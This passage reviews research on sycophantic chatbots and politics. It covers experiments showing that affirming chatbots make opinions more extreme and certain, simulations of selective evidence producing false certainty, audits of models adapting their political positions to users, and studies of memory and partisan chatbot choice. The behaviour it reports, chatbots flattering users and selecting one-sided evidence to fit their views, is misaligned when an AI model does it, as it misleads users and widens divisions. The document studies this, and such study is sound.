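### Three experiments on American politics

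*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, from three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default chatbot. A second group discussed it with a chatbot instructed to validate and affirm their views, and a third with a chatbot instructed to question their views and open them to other perspectives. The control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated how far they supported gun control and how certain they were, both before and after the conversation.

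*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the two later experiments. One repeated the design with 1,019 people and GPT-5, adding abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics. The other, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of facts.

Talking to the sycophantic version made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, according to preprint figures quoted in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). These changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone whose support was 80 would move to about 83. But the chatbot affirmed whatever each user already believed, so supporters and opponents of gun control would move in opposite directions, and the gap between them would widen by about twice the change on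 either side.

Rathje and colleagues conclude that the disagreeable chatbot lowered both extremity and certainty, and Iyer reports that extremity fell by 2.28 points relative to the control group. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the same research more cautiously, writing that explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. If both of Iyer's figures use the control group as the baseline, users of the two instructed chatbots ended up about five points apart in extremity, and nearly half of that gap came from the disagreeable chatbot making its users less extreme.

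Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both had been told whose side to take. People seem to judge a source's bias partly by how far its views differ from their own. This makes sycophancy hard to correct for, because few people discount a source they consider fair.

The sycophantic chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A conversation about abortion contains hardly any evidence about the user's empathy, so this effect went beyond the topic discussed, as the fourth premise of the affirmation argument requires. It is less clear whether the chatbots also changed participants' opinions of other people, because the ratings would rise if participants thought either more of themselves or less of everyone else. The first is more likely after a conversation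 full of praise, but a study of trust would need to measure the two separately.

### Facts and flattery

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some participants talk to a sycophantic or disagreeable chatbot that supported its position with facts, and others to one that only validated or only disagreed. Among those who got facts, the sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme opinions than the disagreeable one did. Among those who got none, the two chatbots' effects on extremity did not detectably differ. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

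Finding no difference between one pair of groups doesn't prove that validation has no effect on opinion, since the comparison could have missed a small effect. But two other experiments fit the same pattern. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested opinions about ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received search results slanted for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant had a strong effect on their opinions, and the tone had a smaller one. Both had less effect on people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. Participants were randomly assigned a slant, so the experiment shows that selected information changes opinions, but not that it pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

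In the experiment on economic decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared three features of their chatbots' replies: the share of arguments that supported the user's inclination, how much the chatbot agreed, and how much it flattered. The share of supporting arguments best predicted what people then chose, and flattery predicted it worst. They also found no sign that flattery made unwelcome information easier to accept.

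If this is right, developers could remove flattery such as "great question" from a chatbot's replies without losing most of its effect on political opinion. A dry, courteous chatbot that listed six accurate facts supporting the user's view and none against it would have a worse effect on political opinion than a gushing one that gave both sides.

### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

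People need not be vain or lazy to be misled in this way. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and someone who applies it perfectly will still go wrong if they misunderstand how the evidence reached them. The rule is:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis H before seeing evidence D. P(D | H) is the probability of seeing D if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of seeing D whether or not H is true. The result, P(H | D), is the probability the person should give to H after seeing D. Odds are easier to work with when there are two rival hypotheses. The person multiplies their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

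Suppose Maria is unsure whether night-time curfews for teenagers reduce crime, and puts the chance at 50%. There are hundreds of studies, but they are unreliable: 60% find a fall in crime if curfews work, and 40% do even if curfews don't work. Maria tells a chatbot that she suspects curfews work, and it describes a study that found a fall in crime. If the chatbot had picked that study at random, the finding would be 1.5 times as likely if curfews work as if they don't (0.6 divided by 0.4). Her odds would rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. Ten such findings in a row, each multiplying her odds by 1.5, would raise them to about 58:1.

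But the chatbot picked studies that fitted Maria's suspicion. With hundreds to choose from, it could find ten supportive ones whether or not curfews work. Such a list is equally probable under both hypotheses (a likelihood ratio of 1), so Maria has learned nothing from it about the effect of curfews.

| Supportive studies shown | Maria's belief if she assumes a random sample | Belief the evidence justifies |
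|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |

Suppose a thousand people like Maria each have a different hunch, and half the hunches are correct. After ten selected studies, all of them are 98% confident but half are still wrong, so they have become much more certain without becoming more accurate. A random sample would have helped them. If curfews don't work, ten random studies would typically include four that found a fall in crime and six that didn't, and Maria's confidence that they do would drop to about 31%.

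Every study in this example is real, and the chatbot described each one correctly. The problem was that it left out other studies, and checking its facts would not have exposed that.

### Testing the idea with a number game

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths prove a more general result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, each user picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to how strongly they believe it, and tells the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot then draws its examples from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would ignore the hypothesis and draw them from the world as it is. After the exchange with the sycophantic chatbot, the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change. This is because the chatbot's overall probability of producing each example equals P(D), the denominator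 in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when averaged over all possible examples, leaving only the original belief. Individual users, however, become more and more confident in the hypothesis they happened to name.

To test whether people behave like this, the researchers recruited 557 participants for a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three numbers must be even. Most people's guesses in such games are too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, players saw a sequence, guessed at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct.

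The groups differed in where the new sequences came from. A player who guessed "up by two" might get 8-10-12 from a chatbot told to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14 from one told to contradict it. Other players got random even numbers from a fixed list, or sequences from an unmodified GPT-5.1.

| Source of new sequences | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
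| Chatbot told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chatbot told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players with random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the unmodified chatbot. About 70% of them still failed, but their confidence fell and they mostly realised that they were failing. Players with the unmodified chatbot failed more often and grew slightly more confident that they had succeeded.

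More players in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% with the confirming chatbot), which could have distorted the averages. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was small enough that it could be due to chance. The game also suits the theory unusually well, since a guess that is narrower than the truth can never fail on examples chosen to match it. Political beliefs are rarely so protected from contrary evidence, and people hold them for reasons that go back years.

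A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise players enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to offer. In that group 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the unmodified chatbot, so praise evidently did not keep people from the answer. Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons why an unmodified chatbot might offer confirming examples, one being that it treats a stated guess as a request for more examples that fit it. A chatbot could therefore mislead users in this way simply by doing what it takes them to be asking, without any tendency to please them.

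### A simulated conversation of 100 rounds

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to much longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to chatbots for weeks. Their study is a computer simulation with no human participants, so its results depend entirely on its assumptions.

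A simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of the two, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way with probability 3/5. It then either reports one at random or says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Its rate of sycophancy is the chance that it tries to strengthen her opinion. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, wrongly assuming that the chatbot is impartial. This repeats for 100 rounds. The study ran 10,000 conversations at each rate and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false claim.

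With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. The chatbot had no aim of its own in any of these runs. If a user happened to voice a doubt early on, the chatbot gave them evidence for it, which made them more likely to voice it again and get more evidence. Users who began with identical beliefs and talked to identical chatbots became certain of opposite things. This may be the simulation's most important result for society, because it shows how a chatbot could divide people who initially agreed.

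Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first limited the chatbot to choosing which true evidence to report. False certainty became rarer, but it still rose with sycophancy. The second gave users full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, so that they could estimate its sycophancy as they talked to it. This helped a great deal, and very sycophantic chatbots became less dangerous than moderate ones because users soon noticed the pattern and stopped listening. Yet at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%, informed users still ended up deluded more often than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk, and informed users were easier to mislead with selected truths than with inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect.

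Several assumptions make the simulated user more vulnerable than a real one. She learns about the question only from the chatbot and spends 100 rounds on a single claim. She also starts undecided, and the researchers found that users who started out leaning towards the truth went wrong less often. But real people may be more vulnerable in other ways, since they do not reason perfectly and many like being told they are right. The simulation therefore shows that sycophancy can produce false certainty in a rational person, but it doesn't measure how many people this happens to.

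Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more reassuring theory, in which users who expect some sycophancy allow for it. Their data give this some support. An ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together, and the effect was larger for participants who used AI at least weekly. The two theories can be reconciled because this one concerns the average user and the other concerns an unlucky minority. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, informed users judged the chatbot's sycophancy about right on average, and only a minority went badly wrong.

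Experiments on warnings have had mixed results on how well real people make such allowances. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that warnings gave no protection in personal disputes. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which general warnings reduced the effect of political persuasion by about 46%. Perhaps people use a warning when a chatbot is trying to change their minds but see little use for it when the chatbot agrees with them.

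### Certainty, extremity and hostility

Certainty, extremity and hostility to opponents are different things, though discussions of AI "echo chambers" often conflate them. Someone could become 98% certain that curfews reduce crime, yet only mildly support them and feel no hostility towards people who oppose them.

Rathje and colleagues report effects on certainty and extremity. Batista and Griffiths measured certainty about a guess in a nonpolitical game, and Chandra and colleagues simulated certainty. None of these studies reports how people came to feel about their political opponents, which *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measures after a conversation with a chatbot.

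Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, report that using a chatbot for political research changed "extremism" no differently from using a search engine. The term can mislead because they counted a change in extremism when someone switched sides by crossing the midpoint of the scale, even if the person's views were no more or less extreme than before, for instance when mild agreement with a conservative statement became mild disagreement.

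Certainty could still lead to hostility. If Maria has seen ten studies in favour of curfews and none against, she will find it hard to understand how an informed person could oppose them. She is left to conclude that her opponents are ignorant, stupid or dishonest. If she had seen six studies on one side and four on the other, the mixed evidence would have given her an innocent explanation for the disagreement. The participants who thought a disagreeable chatbot was biased may have been reasoning in this way. But someone can dismiss a chatbot as biased and still like a neighbour who disagrees with them, and no experiment described here tested whether seeing one-sided facts lowers people's opinion of their opponents.

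### Do ordinary chatbots have these effects?

Rathje and colleagues told their sycophantic chatbot to validate its users. One objection is that hardly anybody uses such a chatbot in ordinary life, and their own results support it. They had predicted that unmodified GPT-4o would also make opinions more extreme, but Iyer reports that it had no significant effect. Conlon and Schwardmann also interpret the experiments as showing no effect from standard models. In their own study, an ordinary chatbot reduced the distance between people with opposite inclinations by 0.22 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic only cancelled that reduction, even though it was more sycophantic than every commercial model they tested.

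Luettgau and colleagues found that even instructing a chatbot to support users' existing beliefs may make little difference to their factual beliefs. In one of their experiments, people in Britain used GPT-4o to research subjects such as climate change, immigration and criminal justice. Users of a version with this instruction afterwards believed true and false statements to about the same degree as users of the unmodified version. This is compatible with the results on gun control, because a person can learn the same facts and still feel more strongly about a policy. It suggests that sycophancy affects factual beliefs less when people are looking something up.

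Ordinary chatbots are sometimes as sycophantic as those instructed to be, as Cheng and colleagues found in cases of personal conflict. In the number game, unmodified GPT-5.1 was as harmful as the chatbot instructed to confirm players' guesses.

That reply works for quarrels and number games but not for the political result, because the unmodified chatbot was tested directly on politics and had no measurable effect. One plausible reason is that developers take more care over political issues such as gun control than over family disputes, and train chatbots to give both sides. That care may not extend to every political conversation. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT that used personas with different politics, reports that ChatGPT tends to adopt the user's framing of an issue. A chatbot that adopts the user's framing may also select facts to fit it, though an audit of replies can't show whether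 this changes anyone's opinion.

For now, the evidence that chatbots make political opinions more certain and extreme applies mainly to chatbots told to take the user's side. But anyone can type "help me show why I'm right about immigration", and an ordinary chatbot will probably supply the kind of one-sided list of facts that moved opinions in the experiments.

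## Personalisation and the choice of agreeable chatbots

A chatbot that can work out which side a user is on can take that side without being told to. Two people who ask the same political question may then get different answers, each close to what they already think. The worry is that this will create private echo chambers, in which people mostly hear their own opinions repeated in conversations that nobody else sees.

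In an early study, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that people searched more selectively when they looked up political subjects with a chatbot. This one-sidedness began with the users' own questions. Researchers have since turned to what chatbots know about their users and which chatbots people choose.

### Four routes to a different answer

Suppose Ruth, a conservative, and Leah, a liberal, both ask a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. A language model composes its reply from all the text it receives, and that text usually includes more than the question. Their answers could differ for four reasons:

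- **Wording.** Ruth mentions her church in the question, and Leah asks how to defend abortion rights. Each has revealed her politics in the conversation itself.
- **Memory.** Both type the same neutral words, but the chatbot's software has kept notes on each of them from earlier conversations. It adds these notes to the question before the model processes it. The model is the same for both women.
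- **Their own instructions.** Many chatbots have a settings page where users can write standing instructions. If Ruth has written "I'm a conservative, so bear that in mind", the software adds this to every conversation until she deletes it.
- **Choice of product.** Ruth uses Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Leah uses Claude. Different companies trained these models and set different rules for political questions, so the answers could differ even if neither chatbot knew anything about its user.

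Users can see what they wrote in a question or on a settings page, but they may not know what a chatbot has stored about them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers have found people have less control over this stored information than companies promised.

### When a user's politics are in the conversation

A single sentence about the user can greatly change a model's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 questions that most divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. The leftward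 shift was smaller partly because the answers already leaned left and had less room to move that way.

Few people introduce themselves like this, and some models may have taken the sentence as a request to answer as a conservative. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran a more natural test, with 7,500 scripted conversations across six systems. Each simulated user revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

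On abortion, the results varied widely by product. OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, so Ruth and Leah would each have heard her own view. Google's Gemma, an open model separate from the one behind the Gemini app, refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but it did not adapt its position to theirs. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

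Five of the six systems held the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking, but all six agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. This contrast suggests that companies have deliberately restrained their chatbots on politics. If so, companies could also loosen that restraint. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its position on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted to conservatives but not to liberals.

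*AI Pandering* found a stronger pattern. Chatbots moved towards endorsing the simulated user's opinion in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The effect was strongest with extreme and confrontational users, which may explain why this audit found more adaptation on matters of fact than Timoneda did. Both studies used invented people, so they show how chatbots respond when a user's politics are clear, but not how often that happens with real users.

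### What memory adds

The best evidence on memory comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State, presented at a conference in April 2026. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted how often a reply failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

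Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile based on that history. The last two columns of the table show the change in percentage points.

| Model | No background | With full history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
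| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Oddly, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from in three of the models. This is probably partly because the researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, which a model may treat as an instruction to please. Knowledge of the user seems to be only part of the cause. When Jain and colleagues replaced the history with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, uncritical replies still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The result for GPT-5.1 shows that this form of memory need not make a model more sycophantic. Companies build their own memory systems differently, and the researchers could not test those directly.

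Mirroring of political views was weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings, but it did when the model had worked out what the student believed. Ratings were then a quarter to half a point higher if the model's guess was very accurate than if it could not guess at all.

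So memory would change what Ruth hears about abortion mainly if her earlier conversations revealed her politics, and many people's conversations don't. The students mostly asked about coursework, computing, food and travel. They rated Claude's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%. The study had so few students that it could easily have missed a small average effect.

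*Recalling Too Well* reports a more uniform result, with memory increasing sycophancy in every combination of three memory systems and five model families. Its simulated users had voiced plausible misconceptions about science, medicine or morality, so the stored notes contained the errors that the models later had to correct. This is a harder test than remembering that someone studies engineering. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. They found that personalisation generally increased the models' emotional alignment with users, while its effect on the models' independence of judgement varied with the role they played.

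Political information in a profile can also affect answers to questions that do not mention politics. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered typical Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT had inferred, and in some of them it recommended going to church. Eight questions are too few to show how common this is.

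*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes letting users pick an ideological "lens" from a menu after seeing a neutral answer, on the grounds that a declared preference is safer than one the model guesses. Ruth would then at least know that she was reading a conservative answer. But a user who always picked the same lens would be deliberately creating an echo chamber.

### Do people choose chatbots that share their politics?

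In experiments, people are moderately inclined to choose chatbots closer to their own politics. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe an earlier experiment by largely the same team in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accurate answers. Paying for accuracy did not stop people from sorting by party, perhaps because they believed the chatbot closer to their own politics was also more accurate.

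About 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The published figures imply that about 65% did so when the models had neutral labels and 77% when they had brand names, so both the answers and the names influenced people's choices. But someone may return to a chatbot because it writes well, so this is not evidence that people leave chatbots that disagree with them. To test that, researchers would have to let people use a chatbot for some time, make it contradict them on politics, and see who switched.

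He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 Americans a choice of two chatbots for checking news headlines. One drew on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one.

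This sorting did less harm than it could have because both chatbots usually got the facts right. Participants' trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot confirmed it, and their trust in a false headline fell by about 0.8 points when a chatbot rejected it. In a companion experiment, 412 people had to use both chatbots, and corrections from the opposing side's chatbot worked nearly as well as those from their own side's. However, true headlines that participants found unwelcome gained less trust when a politically distant chatbot confirmed them.

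The researchers had told both chatbots to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. A partisan chatbot without that instruction could be much less accurate. Participants also believed the chatbots' mistakes, and when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point. People who choose a chatbot for its politics can therefore get the same facts as everyone else, but only if its makers care about accuracy.

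People's stated preferences differ somewhat from their choices. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, and two colleagues surveyed Americans' reactions to political answers from many models. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on that research, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want sycophantic chatbots that kept them in echo chambers. But Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed a chatbot more when it validated them. The same person might sincerely favour balance and still find agreement more pleasant.

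### Chatbots marketed to one side

A few companies sell chatbots as alternatives to the main ones and their supposed liberal bias. These chatbots' answers often don't match the marketing. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots on two political quizzes in 2025. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, gave the most conservative answers. It rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20, while nearly every other chatbot rated both at 50 or declined to answer. But when the researchers repeated their questions, Arya's answers differed 42.5% of the time.

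Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored as liberal. Brookings attributes the score to Perplexity, the general-purpose search engine that supplies the answers. Someone who chose Truth Search to avoid liberal opinions would still have received some, along with links to conservative websites.

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026, and even Arya leaned left. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of cases, only right-leaning ones in 3%, and both sides in the rest. Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of cases and only right-leaning ones in 33%, while Gemini gave both sides in 93%. Arya may have changed since the Brookings test, or the test method may explain the difference. A quiz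 forces a model to pick an option, but its answer to an open question can follow the arguments most common in its training text.

These products show that it is hard to build a chatbot that reliably repeats one side's views. This may become easier as training methods improve, and there is clearly some demand for such chatbots. Hall sees an advantage in having a range of political chatbots, because no single company would dictate values to everyone. But in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall also asks whether it is good for a chatbot chosen for its values to tell people only "things you already believe".

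### Could chatbots drift apart without anyone planning it?

Törnberg and colleagues argue that partisan chatbots could emerge by accident. If conservatives favour one chatbot and liberals another, and each company trains its model on its own users' ratings, the models will diverge politically. That would give users more reason to choose a chatbot by its politics, and the models would diverge further.

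To test the training step, the researchers made two copies of each model and trained them on simulated ratings, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Gentler training reduced this to 3% to 4% in the two models tested. The researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same mix of ratings for comparison, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

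They then simulated the whole cycle with 5,000 users and four chatbots. Each chatbot has a political position from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and users tend to pick one close to their own. After each round, the chatbot's position changes as follows:

new position = old position + η × (audience average − old position) − λ × old position

Here η is how strongly the company trains on its users' feedback, and λ is how strongly it pulls the model back towards neutral. If the audience stays the same, the chatbot's position settles at η / (η + λ) times the audience's average. With the simulation's main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the chatbot ends up five-sixths of the way from neutral to the audience's average, so an audience averaging +0.4 would produce a chatbot at about +0.33. Raising λ to 0.05 would bring it down to +0.2.

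The gap nearly vanished when every chatbot learned from all users' combined feedback. Products with a billion users already combine feedback from people of every political persuasion, which is a reason to doubt that the cycle is far advanced. The risk is greater for smaller products with a partisan audience. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that users respond to the differences this kind of training creates.

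### How much chatbot use is political

A chatbot can become an echo chamber only if people regularly discuss politics with it, and most people seem to do so rarely. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 American adults, in which 61% never got news from chatbots and 4% often did. About three-quarters got news from social media at least sometimes. Interest in chatbots is higher among young people. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 planned to seek election information from chatbots, though 69% expected to rely on social media.

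These surveys count people, and there still seems to be no direct count of political conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a field experiment in which people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for or against universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of these participants. The researchers then changed the platform to create more openings, but the share had still reached only 60% by the end. Other political topics may come up more often than basic income. But if a chatbot that is trying to raise a political subject often gets no opening, one that merely adapts to its users will have few chances to reinforce their politics.

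Even people with strong conspiracy beliefs may accept a chatbot that doesn't simply agree with them. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which such people responded well to news chatbots that gave several points of view. This doesn't show that they would choose a balanced chatbot over an agreeable one.

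### Observation, laboratory result or forecast?

The idea that chatbots could create private echo chambers is still a prediction, although laboratory results support parts of it. Jain told MIT News that people who talk to a model for a long time and start to outsource their thinking to it may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". The students in Jain's study used their chatbot for two weeks, but the study didn't measure whether they heard fewer opposing views as a result.

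To observe an echo chamber, researchers would need to follow ordinary users for months, with their consent, and record both what their chatbots told them about politics and what they read and heard elsewhere. Ruth might get a conservative answer about abortion from her chatbot and still hear more from the other side than she did when she got her news from a conservative website. Or she might stop asking her liberal sister and hear less disagreement than before, even if her chatbot is fairly balanced.

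## Whether AI draws opinions together

Ruth and Leah may get different answers about abortion, but if they ask whether vaccines cause autism, they will probably get much the same answer from whichever chatbot they use. The convergence argument starts from questions like this. It requires that chatbots give different people similar answers, that those answers are reasonably accurate, and that people change their minds in response.

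### Similar answers, profitable accuracy and patient explanation

In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews (2026) argues that chatbots agree with one another because companies train them on very similar text. He gives the example of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer shot dead in her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When X users asked Musk's chatbot, Grok, to analyse the video of the shooting, it answered that she had not. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar responses.

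Matthews compares chatbots to American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts, so most viewers heard roughly the same account of the day. On social media, by contrast, two neighbours can see contradictory accounts.

One answer from Grok proves little, but there is broader evidence that chatbots agree on facts. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests in which users of X asked Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. The two systems usually agreed and rarely disagreed strongly. When accessed through its interface for software developers, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, but that result doesn't cover the version of Grok that people use on X.

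The second premise, which Kotran also describes, is that companies have a commercial incentive to make their chatbots accurate. Dan Williams made this part of the argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes Williams as saying that the race to sell expert-level intelligence "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content". Companies also risk lawsuits if their chatbots give dangerous advice. Vox adds that a company would struggle to make a model irrational about politics without also making it worse at legal or financial work.

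This incentive is weaker for a company with few business customers. Such a company might compete for people's attention, as social media companies do, and flattery could then be more profitable than accuracy.

The third premise is that chatbots are unusually good at explaining things. Williams points out that they can answer a person's particular doubts about vaccines for as long as the person wants, without getting tired or condescending. People may feel humiliated if they concede to an expert in public, but a conversation with a chatbot is private.

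Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots, Hvylya reports. He expects an effect "at the margin". He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in how people get information. Matthews is also unsure, mainly because of sycophancy.

### What Burn-Murdoch's test measured

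Burn-Murdoch tested the argument in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, 2026), using tens of thousands of survey responses about policies and political beliefs. He examined how popular chatbots might influence people who held those opinions. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

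All the chatbots steered conversations away from the extremes. Grok pushed towards the centre-right, which moved most people rightwards but hardline conservatives towards the middle. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed towards the centre-left. This held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

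No human user took part in these conversations. According to a critical article in UnHerd, a British opinion site, Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and then calculated each user's new opinion with a fixed formula:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Much of the result follows from the formula. Suppose 0 is the far left, 10 is the far right, and a user starts at 9. If the chatbot's answer is at 6, the user moves to 8.4. If the chatbot flatters the user with an answer at 8, the user still moves towards the centre, to 8.8. Only an answer beyond 9 could make this user more extreme.

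People don't always move toward the average of their own position and a chatbot's. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, affirming chatbots made people's opinions more extreme, whereas averaging two positions that already agree would leave them unchanged.

UnHerd also makes a fair objection to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch justified the weight by citing an experiment in which chatbots were instructed to persuade people, whereas ordinary chatbots have no such instructions. The article's complaint that he completely ignored sycophancy is unfair, because he reports a version of the test in which the chatbots knew the user's politics.

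The test suggests that the models' answers are usually more moderate than the views of committed partisans, even when the models have information about a user's politics. It can't show how much those answers would shift anyone's views.

Tests in Scandinavia have produced partly similar results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The texts did not favour any one party in parliament and usually fell near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, particularly on migration, crime and gender.

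In Denmark, however, researchers concluded that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when users asked whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). Both results can be right, because a model might write balanced essays about taxes and schools but keep naming the same few parties when a user asks it to name one.

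### How far a conversation can move an opinion

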